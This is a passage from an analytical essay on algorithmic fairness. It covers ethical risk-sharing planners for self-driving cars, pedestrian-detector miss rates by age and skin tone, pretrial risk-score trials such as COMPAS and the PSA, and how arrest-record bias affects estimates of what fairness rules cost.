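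The responsibility term can also change which path the planner chooses. Suppose the other driver caused the danger by breaking a traffic rule, so the planner counts only half of that driver's risk. The totals become 8, 10 and 7.7, and the third path now has the lowest total. Compared with the first path, it reduces the cyclist's risk from 6 to 3.8 and raises the other driver's from 2 to 3.8. The planner also assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because its weight creates danger, even if its driver does nothing wrong.

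Geisslinger and colleagues say that their formula never gives the car a reason to endanger a responsible person for no benefit. This is true only if the discount is averaged over road users, like the Bayes term, but the preprint prints it as a plain sum. With three road users and a discount of one half, extra risk to the rule-breaker would count as an improvement in the combined Bayes and responsibility terms of the printed version. Responsibility is also hard to judge in practice. The researchers note that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and the car can't be expected to know which.

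The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. It was compared with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Because most risks were close to zero, the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners produced similar risks for the self-driving car, but the ethical one produced much lower risks for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

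When measured by the harm in crashes that occurred, the ethical planner's advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also left responsibility out of the test, since the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. The results support the idea that a car can protect others with little added risk to its passengers, but they don't show that all four principles work together.

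### Whether a car may put its passengers first

A company could still find the selfish planner easier to sell. Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that it would be wrong to sell cars that always favour their occupants. In one example, a bus carrying 31 people swerves into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Protecting the occupant means about 28 expected deaths instead of fewer than one.

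Berkey also argues that if the first buyers of self-driving cars are mostly rich, cars that favour their occupants will move risk onto poorer people in ordinary vehicles. Berkey holds that everyone should face equal risk on the road unless there is a compelling moral reason for an exception, and reducing total harm is usually such a reason. This principle would therefore rule out the second path in the example. It may also count against the first, because Berkey thinks cyclists and pedestrians should bear less of the risk than people in vehicles, who create more of it.

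One objection is that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that safety on the road shouldn't depend on what people can afford. The practical conclusion is only that companies have a duty not to be the first to sell a car that always favours its occupants. Once one company does so, it is probably permissible for its competitors to do the same. Many people in the 2016 surveys preferred such a car, so that duty might not last long without regulation. The argument about wealth is also weaker if most self-driving cars are taxis that people on ordinary incomes can afford.

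### Risk from another driver's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. A self-driving car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may predict its own path exactly, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. The car's risk estimate leaves out that driver's uncertainty. The researchers also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. This second criticism seems overstated, since the Munich harm model gives a cyclist and a car very different values.

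Researchers built a planner that can minimise the risk to the self-driving car, to other road users, or to both. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and highways. Compared with considering only the risk to the car, considering both raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because the car put itself in too much danger.

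The combined approach didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what people expect a self-driving car to do are at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the simulated vehicles didn't react to the car.

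### Whom the detector misses

Both planners can protect only the people the car has detected. Some of the group comparisons from the earlier cases also apply to detection. Researchers can compare miss rates between groups, because they can look at the image and record whether a missed pedestrian was a child or an adult. They cannot do the same for false positive rates or positive predictive values, because when a detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, there is no person whose age or skin tone they could record.

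For a detector, equal opportunity means equal miss rates across groups, so that people who are present have the same chance of being detected. Chouldechova's equation doesn't put this goal in conflict with predictive parity, because a false alarm occurs where there is no person and so doesn't belong to any group. Designers still have to choose how confident the detector must be before the car acts on a detection. Accepting less confident detections finds more people but also produces more false alarms and needless braking.

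An early study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), raised concerns about how skin tone affects pedestrian detection. It tested eight detectors using average precision, which reflects both missed people and false reports. A person counted as detected only if the detector's box overlapped closely enough with the correct box. Under a strict overlap rule, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. Under a looser rule, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%, so most of the gap under the strict rule seems to come from less exact boxes rather than missed people.

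The test images included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for this group could be off by as much as 17 percentage points. They also trained a detector with more weight on mistakes about darker-skinned people. When those mistakes counted three times as much as usual, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, which left a gap of 5.1 percentage points.

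In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured miss rates directly. They labelled pedestrians in 8,311 street images by apparent age and sex, used existing labels for skin tone, and ran eight detectors on the images. The table gives the average miss rates.

| Pedestrians | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
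| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The largest gap by far was between children and adults. The detectors missed women and men at nearly equal rates by day, but at night they missed women more often, by a statistically significant margin. The average difference by skin tone was small and not statistically significant. Five of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them by a statistically significant margin, although the 2019 study might lead readers to expect the opposite.

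Detectors probably miss children more often because children are smaller and take up less of the image. More accurate detectors still had this gap. Faster R-CNN, among the most accurate in the study, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a gap of 21 percentage points. The least accurate detector missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, a gap of 17 points. The figures for children are less certain because the images contained 591 children and 19,524 adults, but all eight detectors missed children significantly more often.

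A car takes many images as it approaches a pedestrian, so missing the person in one image doesn't mean it will hit them. If misses in successive images were independent, the average detector would miss a child ten times in a row about once in 3,800 approaches, and an adult about once in 1.75 million. A child would then be more than 400 times as likely as an adult to be missed in all ten images, although less than twice as likely to be missed in any one. Real misses are not independent, because a child who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. The actual ratio is therefore uncertain, but a modest gap in single images could lead to a larger one over a whole approach.

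*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 194,909 pedestrians and some newer detectors, but compared poses instead of age, sex or skin tone. On average, the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, which is worrying because pedestrians crossing the road usually appear side-on. Hiding a joint in the lower body, as a parked car easily can, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for hiding part of the head.

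Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite the 2019 study as evidence that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people in low light. In that study's night images, however, detectors scored higher on darker-skinned people, of whom there were only 15.

Several of the detectors in these studies are old. Faster R-CNN, for example, dates from 2015. All three studies tested detectors on single camera images, whereas many self-driving cars combine video with radar and laser sensors. Their miss rates are therefore not estimates for cars on the road today. The gap for children is still worth testing for in current systems, because children are smaller than adults and the more accurate detectors in the 2023 study had not closed the gap.

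### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, publishes comparisons of its cars in real traffic with human drivers. In these comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes over the same distance.

Waymo's recent problems are very different from the classroom dilemma of choosing whom to harm. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It has also had to recall its software to correct faults. In the freeway incidents, the cars failed to respond properly to a road closure that most human drivers would have understood.

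The German code's opening principles, which Bonnefon and colleagues quote in their 2019 article, allow a government to license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars meet this standard on city streets. However, the standard concerns total harm, as the Bayes term does. Harm could fall sharply overall but much less for children or cyclists, so a regulator who cared about equality or the worst-off would also need injury figures for each group.

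## Choosing a definition by context, or changing the decision

It seems sensible to require a pedestrian detector to have equal miss rates across groups, but that doesn't mean courts and banks should equalize their error rates too. The right definition of fairness may depend on what a decision gives people and on what could justify giving some of them more. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose a rule for choosing a definition based on this idea. Other critics think the choice matters less than it seems, because the main injustices arise before the prediction or in what officials do with it.

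### Fair equality of chances

The rule starts from a view of what a just outcome would be. Let *U* now be the benefit or harm that the decision brings a person, and let *J* be whatever justifies giving some people more of it than others, such as need or past conduct. Fair equality of chances requires people with the same *J* to have the same expected *U*, whatever their group:

E(*U* | *J* = j, *A* = a) = E(*U* | *J* = j, *A* = b), for every value j

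The groups must be socially salient, meaning that membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Suppose a court acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, because a useful clue happens to correlate with birthdays. Each wrongful conviction is unjust, but the procedure passes, since nobody's social standing depends on their date of birth. If the court convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, it fails, even if race didn't cause the difference. Loi and colleagues can also use this requirement to answer Hedden's coins and Long's graded papers. Rooms and course sections aren't socially salient, so those examples can't show that fairness never requires equal error rates across races.

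Under the rule, equalized odds applies when the decision itself provides the benefit and people's later behaviour justifies differences in who receives it. In one example, a city pays families to keep children in school, and a just scheme would pay for exactly those children who would otherwise leave early. Among children who would leave, the chance of payment must then be the same for every race, and the same applies among children who would stay anyway.

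This can look odd in practice. Suppose 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would leave early, and the city pays for 75% of those who would leave and 25% of those who would stay. Among the children it doesn't pay for, 10 of 55 Black children (18%) and 5 of 65 white children (8%) leave. Loi and colleagues accept that this is counterintuitive, but every violation of the rival criterion is counterintuitive too.

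Fairness requires equal predictive values when the roles are reversed, so that the decision justifies differences in the later event, which is now the benefit or harm. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and advises the riskiest drivers not to. If a warning makes drivers responsible for what happens next, people who received the same advice should have the same chance of surviving. They admit that they chose an unusual moral theory to get this result.

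Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use a similar framework but also ask how to spread the benefit among people with equal claims. It could be spread equally, or in a way that makes the worst-off group's average as high as possible, gives that group extra weight, or guarantees every group a minimum. The usual group criteria assume equality, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also observes.

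### The same rule for bail and loans

Applied to courts and banks, the rule gives different results for different moral premises.

| Decision | Benefit | What justifies a difference | What fairness requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Release | Whether the defendant would reoffend | Equalized odds |
| Bail | Release | The risk shown by the evidence | Equal chances of release at each level of risk |
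| Loan | Approval | Whether the applicant would repay | Equalized odds, or equal opportunity if only people who would repay have a claim |
| Loan | Approval | Nothing, because past exclusion shaped the risks | Demographic parity |
| Loan | Cover for the risk of default | The interest rate the borrower pays | Equal default rates at each interest rate |

The last row is based on an argument about insurance, cited by Loi and colleagues, that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims. Extra interest is a kind of premium for the risk of default. A bank might therefore owe applicants equal opportunity when it approves loans and something close to calibration when it sets interest rates.

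The bank with three score bands approved 86% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. That is unfair if loans should depend on whether applicants would actually repay. If loans should depend on the chance of repayment given the bank's evidence, the same decisions are fair, because everyone in a band gets the same decision.

Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, is harder to justify for bail, where the high-risk label itself would have to justify worse treatment. The warning can do that at the racetrack because a driver can heed it and stay out of the car, but a defendant can't do anything about a label.

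The rule doesn't determine which premise is correct, so people who accept it can still disagree about COMPAS. But they would at least be arguing about what justifies detention, which is a better question than which fraction to compare. Many real decisions also fit none of the standard criteria. A loan helps a borrower who repays and can hurt one who defaults, so its benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. In such cases, Loi and colleagues say, the rule implies neither equalized odds nor equal predictive values. They also present it as a necessary condition for fairness, so a procedure could meet it and still be unfair for other reasons.

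Some views of equal opportunity require more than any rule for approving loans can achieve. In their textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three views. The narrow view is that a bank should treat people alike if they are alike now. The middle view is that it should disregard differences that past injustice produced. The broad view is that society should ensure that people of similar ability and ambition can achieve similar things, which depends on schools, housing and jobs as well as credit.

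### Green's proposal

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues for reform on this broader scale. Green calls the usual approach formal fairness because it examines one decision in isolation. To illustrate its limits, Green considers a tool that predicts reoffending perfectly. The tool would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, but at Broward's base rates it would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Detaining everyone it flagged would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create. Green thinks these conditions produce a real difference in crime, beyond any bias in arrest records.

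The alternative, substantive fairness, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. For bail, Green answers yes to both, because detention takes away people's freedom, makes conviction more likely and damages their job prospects. If both answers were no, the ordinary fairness tests would be appropriate.

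They then look for reforms before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime in disadvantaged communities, and legislatures can repeal offences that earlier legislatures created to control minorities. After the decision, courts can detain fewer people and offer support to those rated high-risk. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no increase in reoffending.

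They wait until the final step to consider whether an algorithm would help. It might clear old criminal records automatically, direct support to high-risk defendants, or reveal racial patterns in police stops, but it might also be unnecessary.

These reforms would ease the mathematical conflict but not remove it while base rates differ. Suppose the base rate for Black defendants in Broward fell halfway to the rate for white defendants, from 51.4% to 45.4%. If both groups had equal predictive values and false negative rates, the ratio of Black to white false positive rates would fall from 1.63 to 1.28. Changing the consequences could do more. In Chouldechova's hypothetical court, cutting the range of sentences from 12 months to two would shrink the racial gap in time served by people who would not reoffend from about 2.6 months to 0.4.

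The same conflict can also arise within the reforms. If a support programme has 100 places and 300 high-risk defendants want one, somebody has to choose among them, much as the city had to choose which children to pay for. Green accepts that substantive fairness offers a sequence of questions rather than a precise plan.

### Narayanan's three objections

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Would it then be just to use COMPAS? Narayanan describes three kinds of objection to predicting crime before trial:

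- The system may treat some defendants worse than others, for example because of race.
- It may deny any defendant what the state owes them. Jailing people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and they may be unable to understand or challenge the score.
- It may do wider damage. Jailing many people from one community harms those left behind, and a new tool may delay deeper reforms.

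Fairness metrics address only unequal treatment. Narayanan complains that the debate about metrics has crowded out the question of whether pretrial detention is legitimate, which he doesn't try to settle.

Narayanan thinks fairness is a property of the whole system that makes the decision, including the officials, their rules and any right of appeal, so treating it as a property of an algorithm is a category error. Like Hellman, Narayanan sees a gap in error rates as a warning sign, and thinks designers should never treat equal rates as a constraint to satisfy.

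Narayanan also wants researchers to study how high the threshold should be, and describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This fits Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula for the threshold, which implies that if detention does as much harm as the crime it would prevent, a court should detain only people who are certain to offend.

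Much of this criticism applies equally to judges who detain people without using a risk score. The argument specific to algorithms is Narayanan's claim that a score's statistics are only loosely related to what happens to people. Studies of judges who receive scores can test this claim.

### What judges do with risk scores

Risk assessment in Kentucky helped white defendants more than Black defendants because of how judges responded to it, not because of the scores themselves. In a 2018 study that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within a county, release rose by similar amounts for both races.

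For example, suppose the release rate rises by 10 percentage points in rural counties and 2 points in cities, and 80% of white defendants but only 30% of Black defendants are in rural counties. The release rate then rises by an average of 8.4 points for white defendants and 4.4 points for Black defendants. An audit of the score's error rates would not reveal this difference.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race helped predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. Departures linked to race led to longer sentences for Black defendants, while those linked to the other traits were more lenient. Some of that leniency may be justified, since judges often regard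 young people as less culpable and the tool did not take this into account. The tool's influence faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly assigned the scores, which neither study did. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of first hearings included the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risks of new crime and missed court dates from 1 to 6. It also includes a bail recommendation, which the judge can accept, modify or ignore, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

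*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions changed modestly for defendants with a high score of 5 for new crime.

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The changes had no detectable effect on crime. Across all cases, new criminal activity occurred before the case ended in 27% of those without the PSA and 28% of those with it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

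*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 of these cases. Judges made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 76% of the time when they saw it. They released about 75% of defendants without cash bail either way, so the PSA mostly changed which defendants had to pay bail.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect on crime: the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay a small amount. Before these findings were available, the county announced in a memo that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019,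 *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

A larger trial in four Utah counties found a bigger change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers the first arrests of 9,855 people, whose judges decided on bail from paperwork, without a hearing. Judges released defendants without cash bail in 24% of cases when they had the PSA and 18% when they didn't. They still rejected most of its recommendations for release. When the PSA recommended release, judges granted it in about 28% of cases if they could see the recommendation and 20% if they couldn't. The published figures imply that about 17% of defendants whose judges had the PSA were rearrested within two years, compared with 16% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

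Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing, because it predicts what a defendant will do if released without cash bail rather than how bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest without bail, and cash bail would cut the first one's risk to 20% but leave the second's at 40%. Both get the same score, although bail would help only in the first case. Calibrating the score or equalizing its error rates would not fix this.

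Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable but weaker. When Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA along with other reforms, it released more defendants with no rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The score may not be the cause, since the county already used a different one and changed several policies at once. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. That would reduce a 40% incarceration rate to about 30%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools affected racial disparities.

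For courts, these results largely support Narayanan's claim. Suppose a score had COMPAS's 21-point gap in false positive rates, and a high score made cash bail 13 percentage points more likely, as a score of 5 did in Dane County. The gap would add only about 3 points to the racial difference in cash bail among people who would not reoffend. The claim is much less convincing for lending, because when a bank's software approves or refuses applications automatically, applicants whom the score wrongly rates as bad risks are refused.

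### Courts without scores

Defenders of fairness metrics can accept most of this and still ask what courts should do while legislators debate Green's reforms, since judges will keep deciding whom to detain. If a court stops using its risk score, each judge still applies some unwritten threshold, and the conflict between definitions remains.

Unaided judgment can also be very inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of missing court or reoffending almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities.

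Those results come from a simulated algorithm that no judge could override, and real tools may do worse. In the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to more mistakes than leaving the decision to judges, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. In another study that Narayanan cites, about 10% of judges beat an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked. So the case against unaided judgment supports using a tool only if local evidence shows that it improves on the judges who would otherwise decide.

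The need for a threshold is harder to avoid, and neither critic denies that need. Green keeps the formal tests for some decisions, and Narayanan wants officials to state their goals openly so that the public can dispute them. Dane County's trial gives no reason to think that dropping the PSA would have done measurable harm. But judges there required cash from about a quarter of defendants with or without the PSA, and the county would still have to decide whether that was too many.

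## What a fairness rule costs, and whether the outcome is measured fairly

A court that has to set a cutoff can ask how much safety it gives up by making that cutoff satisfy a fairness rule. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), an influential early answer, used the Broward County records to estimate how much violent crime would increase under each of three rules.

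| Rule | Detainees whom a safety-only rule would release | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Their sample was 3,377 Black and white defendants who had either been arrested for violence within two years or spent two years outside jail without such an arrest. The researchers trained a new risk model on everything in the records except race. It ranked 75% of pairs of defendants correctly, compared with 73% for COMPAS. For each rule, they looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while satisfying the rule and jailing exactly 30% of defendants. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the effects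 on the rest.

Because the court always jails 30% of defendants, each lower-risk person it detains takes the place of a higher-risk person. Out of 1,000 defendants it jails 300, and demographic parity changes who fills 51 of those places. Suppose 70 of the 700 people released under the safety-only rule commit a violent crime. A 9% increase would then mean about six more. However, the safety-only rule jails 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the figures are 32% and 14%. These estimates of the effects of demographic parity require exact equality. A rule that tolerated a gap of a few points would replace fewer higher-risk detainees with lower-risk ones and add less violent crime.

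"Violent crime" here means an arrest for violence, since nobody has a record of the crimes themselves. If police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 300 people with an 80% chance of reoffending, 300 with a 60% chance and 400 with a 20% chance, so half of each group reoffends. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest three-quarters of its reoffenders, but only half of the second group's.

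A tool is trained on the arrest records, with people's neighbourhoods as an input. It gives the three kinds of people scores of 60%, 45% and 15% in the first group, and 40%, 30% and 10% in the second. The scores are perfectly calibrated to rearrest. A court treats everyone who scores 40% or above as high risk.

| | First group, by rearrest | First group, by reoffending | Second group, by rearrest | Second group, by reoffending |
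|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 37.5% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Positive rate | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45.6% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 16% | 52% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.5% | 70% | 40% | 80% |

Calibration fails badly when the scores are compared with actual reoffending. People in the first group who score 45% have a 60% chance of reoffending, while people in the second group who score only 40% have an 80% chance. The ratio of the false positive rates grows from 1.9 to 3. The false negative rates stay the same only because, within each group, police catch the same share of reoffenders at every score.

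The downside of the fairness rule changes too. The court jails 600 people from the first group and 300 from the second. Under demographic parity it would jail 450 from each, swapping 150 people with a 60% risk for 150 others with the same risk. Rearrests among the people it releases would rise by 12%, but the number who actually reoffend would stay at 340. If the court could jail only 600 people, going by the scores it would take all of them from the first group. Demographic parity would then raise rearrests among those released from 310 to 325 but cut the number who actually reoffend from 580 to 520.

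Leaving out information can help in this situation. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that the right choice of predictors depends on how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. If the example tool ignored neighbourhood, it would give scores of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% in both groups, and people with the same true risk would get the same score. In an earlier example, a bank did harm by ignoring income, but its repayment records were accurate.

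### Which way the arrest records lean

Nobody can observe all offending, so Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, ask how many undetected reoffenders it would take to overturn a conclusion about fairness. In one case, they assume that white defendants in Broward reoffended as often as Black defendants, but police caught fewer of them. In ProPublica's table, that would mean about 296 undetected white reoffenders. If COMPAS flagged the same share of them as of the known ones, the white false positive rate would fall from 23.5% to 16.3%, and the white predictive value would rise from 59% to 77%. The Black figures would stay at 44.8% and 63%, so both gaps would widen and COMPAS would look less fair. The researchers found that most other assumptions about who escaped arrest also widened the gaps.

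A small amount of undetected reoffending can also overturn a finding about calibration. In the researchers' worst case, 20 undetected white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, are enough for COMPAS to fail a standard statistical test of calibration by race. Conversely, a tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania records seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but it could be calibrated to true offending if just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

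*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) similarly warns that auditing a risk tool by comparing people with the same arrest history can make it look less biased, because those people may have committed different numbers of offences. The paper instead uses national survey data to estimate offending.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the problem with arrests but argue that it matters less for serious crime. They cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime matched the mix that victims and offenders reported.

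*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery and aggravated assault but small for murder and rape.

Most of this gap reflects where the offences happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, arrest rates for the two races were similar. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less.

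If Black violent offenders in Broward were also less likely to be arrested, the 2017 study underestimated how much a fairness rule would harm public safety. But the data came from 16 states that did not include Florida, and they leave out unreported crimes. The evidence of bias against Black people is much stronger for drug arrests, so bias is more likely to affect ProPublica's measure, which counts many kinds of new offences, than a measure of violent offences alone.

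### The argument that the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, challenge the 2017 estimate directly. They first ask whether race affects a person's COMPAS score when other recorded characteristics are the same, and they use three methods to find out:

- Weighting gives more weight to people who are rare in their group, so that the groups have similar characteristics overall. If Black defendants are younger on average, young Black defendants count for less.
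- Matching pairs Black defendants with similar people of other races and drops people who have no good match.
- A causal forest repeatedly splits the records into sets of similar people, then estimates the effect of race within each set.

By their estimates, Black defendants score 12% to 19% higher than similar people. This gap can be read as an effect of race only if the recorded characteristics capture every other relevant difference. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of prior offences, and it includes a recommended supervision level that probably depends on the score itself. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the word "causal" suggests.

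Next, they separate bias in the data from bias that a model adds. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to have a high COMPAS score. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to reproduce the high and low labels, and the ratio rose to 2.66 in its predictions. They attribute 79% of the final disparity to the data and 21% to the model. But 21% is the increase relative to the original disparity, and the model's share of the final disparity is 17%.

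A model can amplify a disparity by choosing the likelier label. Suppose 60% of people with one kind of file have high scores, compared with 40% of people with another kind. A model that tries to get as many labels right as possible will call everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 100. This experiment used COMPAS's own scores as its data, so it measures how much disparity an imitation of COMPAS adds to those scores. It doesn't measure how much COMPAS adds to any bias in arrests.

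The paper then trains models under two fairness rules, again using the COMPAS labels, and checks them against two years of reoffending records. Its tables give these results for 1,244 people.

| | No rule (first run) | Demographic parity | No rule (second run) | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled low risk | 65% | 98% | 52% | 75% |
| Others labelled low risk | 87% | 99% | 78% | 90% |
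| Recorded reoffenders labelled low risk | 231 of 441 | 421 of 441 | 151 of 441 | 261 of 441 |
| Other people labelled high risk | 90 of 803 | 3 of 803 | 141 of 803 | 39 of 803 |
| Correct labels | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The first rule achieved parity by labelling almost everyone low risk. The second barely changed overall accuracy, because 102 fewer people were wrongly labelled high risk and 110 more reoffenders were labelled low risk. But it did not equalize the error rates on this test. Among people with no recorded reoffence, the model flagged 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others. Both fair models label far fewer people high risk than the originals do, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fairness from the effect of flagging fewer people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the share of people in jail constant.

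Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument does not depend on these accuracy figures. A court wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but arrest records show only whom the police arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users. They argue that if a fairness rule corrects for no more than the bias in arrest records, it does not make the public less safe, even if it makes rearrest harder to predict. The example with two groups that commit crime at the same rate shows that this can happen.

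Their argument assumes that arrests exaggerate Black offending by at least as much as the rule corrects for, and that they do so for the kinds of crime the court cares about. A defender of the 2017 estimate can reply that it counted only violence. Broward's violent rearrest rates were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. If both groups had actually reoffended at the same rate, a white violent offender would have been only 57% as likely to be arrested as a Black one, but the data from 16 states suggest that white violent offenders are more likely to be arrested.

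The defender can add that a court with a bad measure of crime should look for a better one, since a fairness rule might correct too much or too little. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that this could happen and suggest not using drug arrests at all to predict reoffending. Their criticism is strong against tools that predict any arrest but much weaker against an estimate based on violent arrests.

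### Mortgages and the loans nobody made

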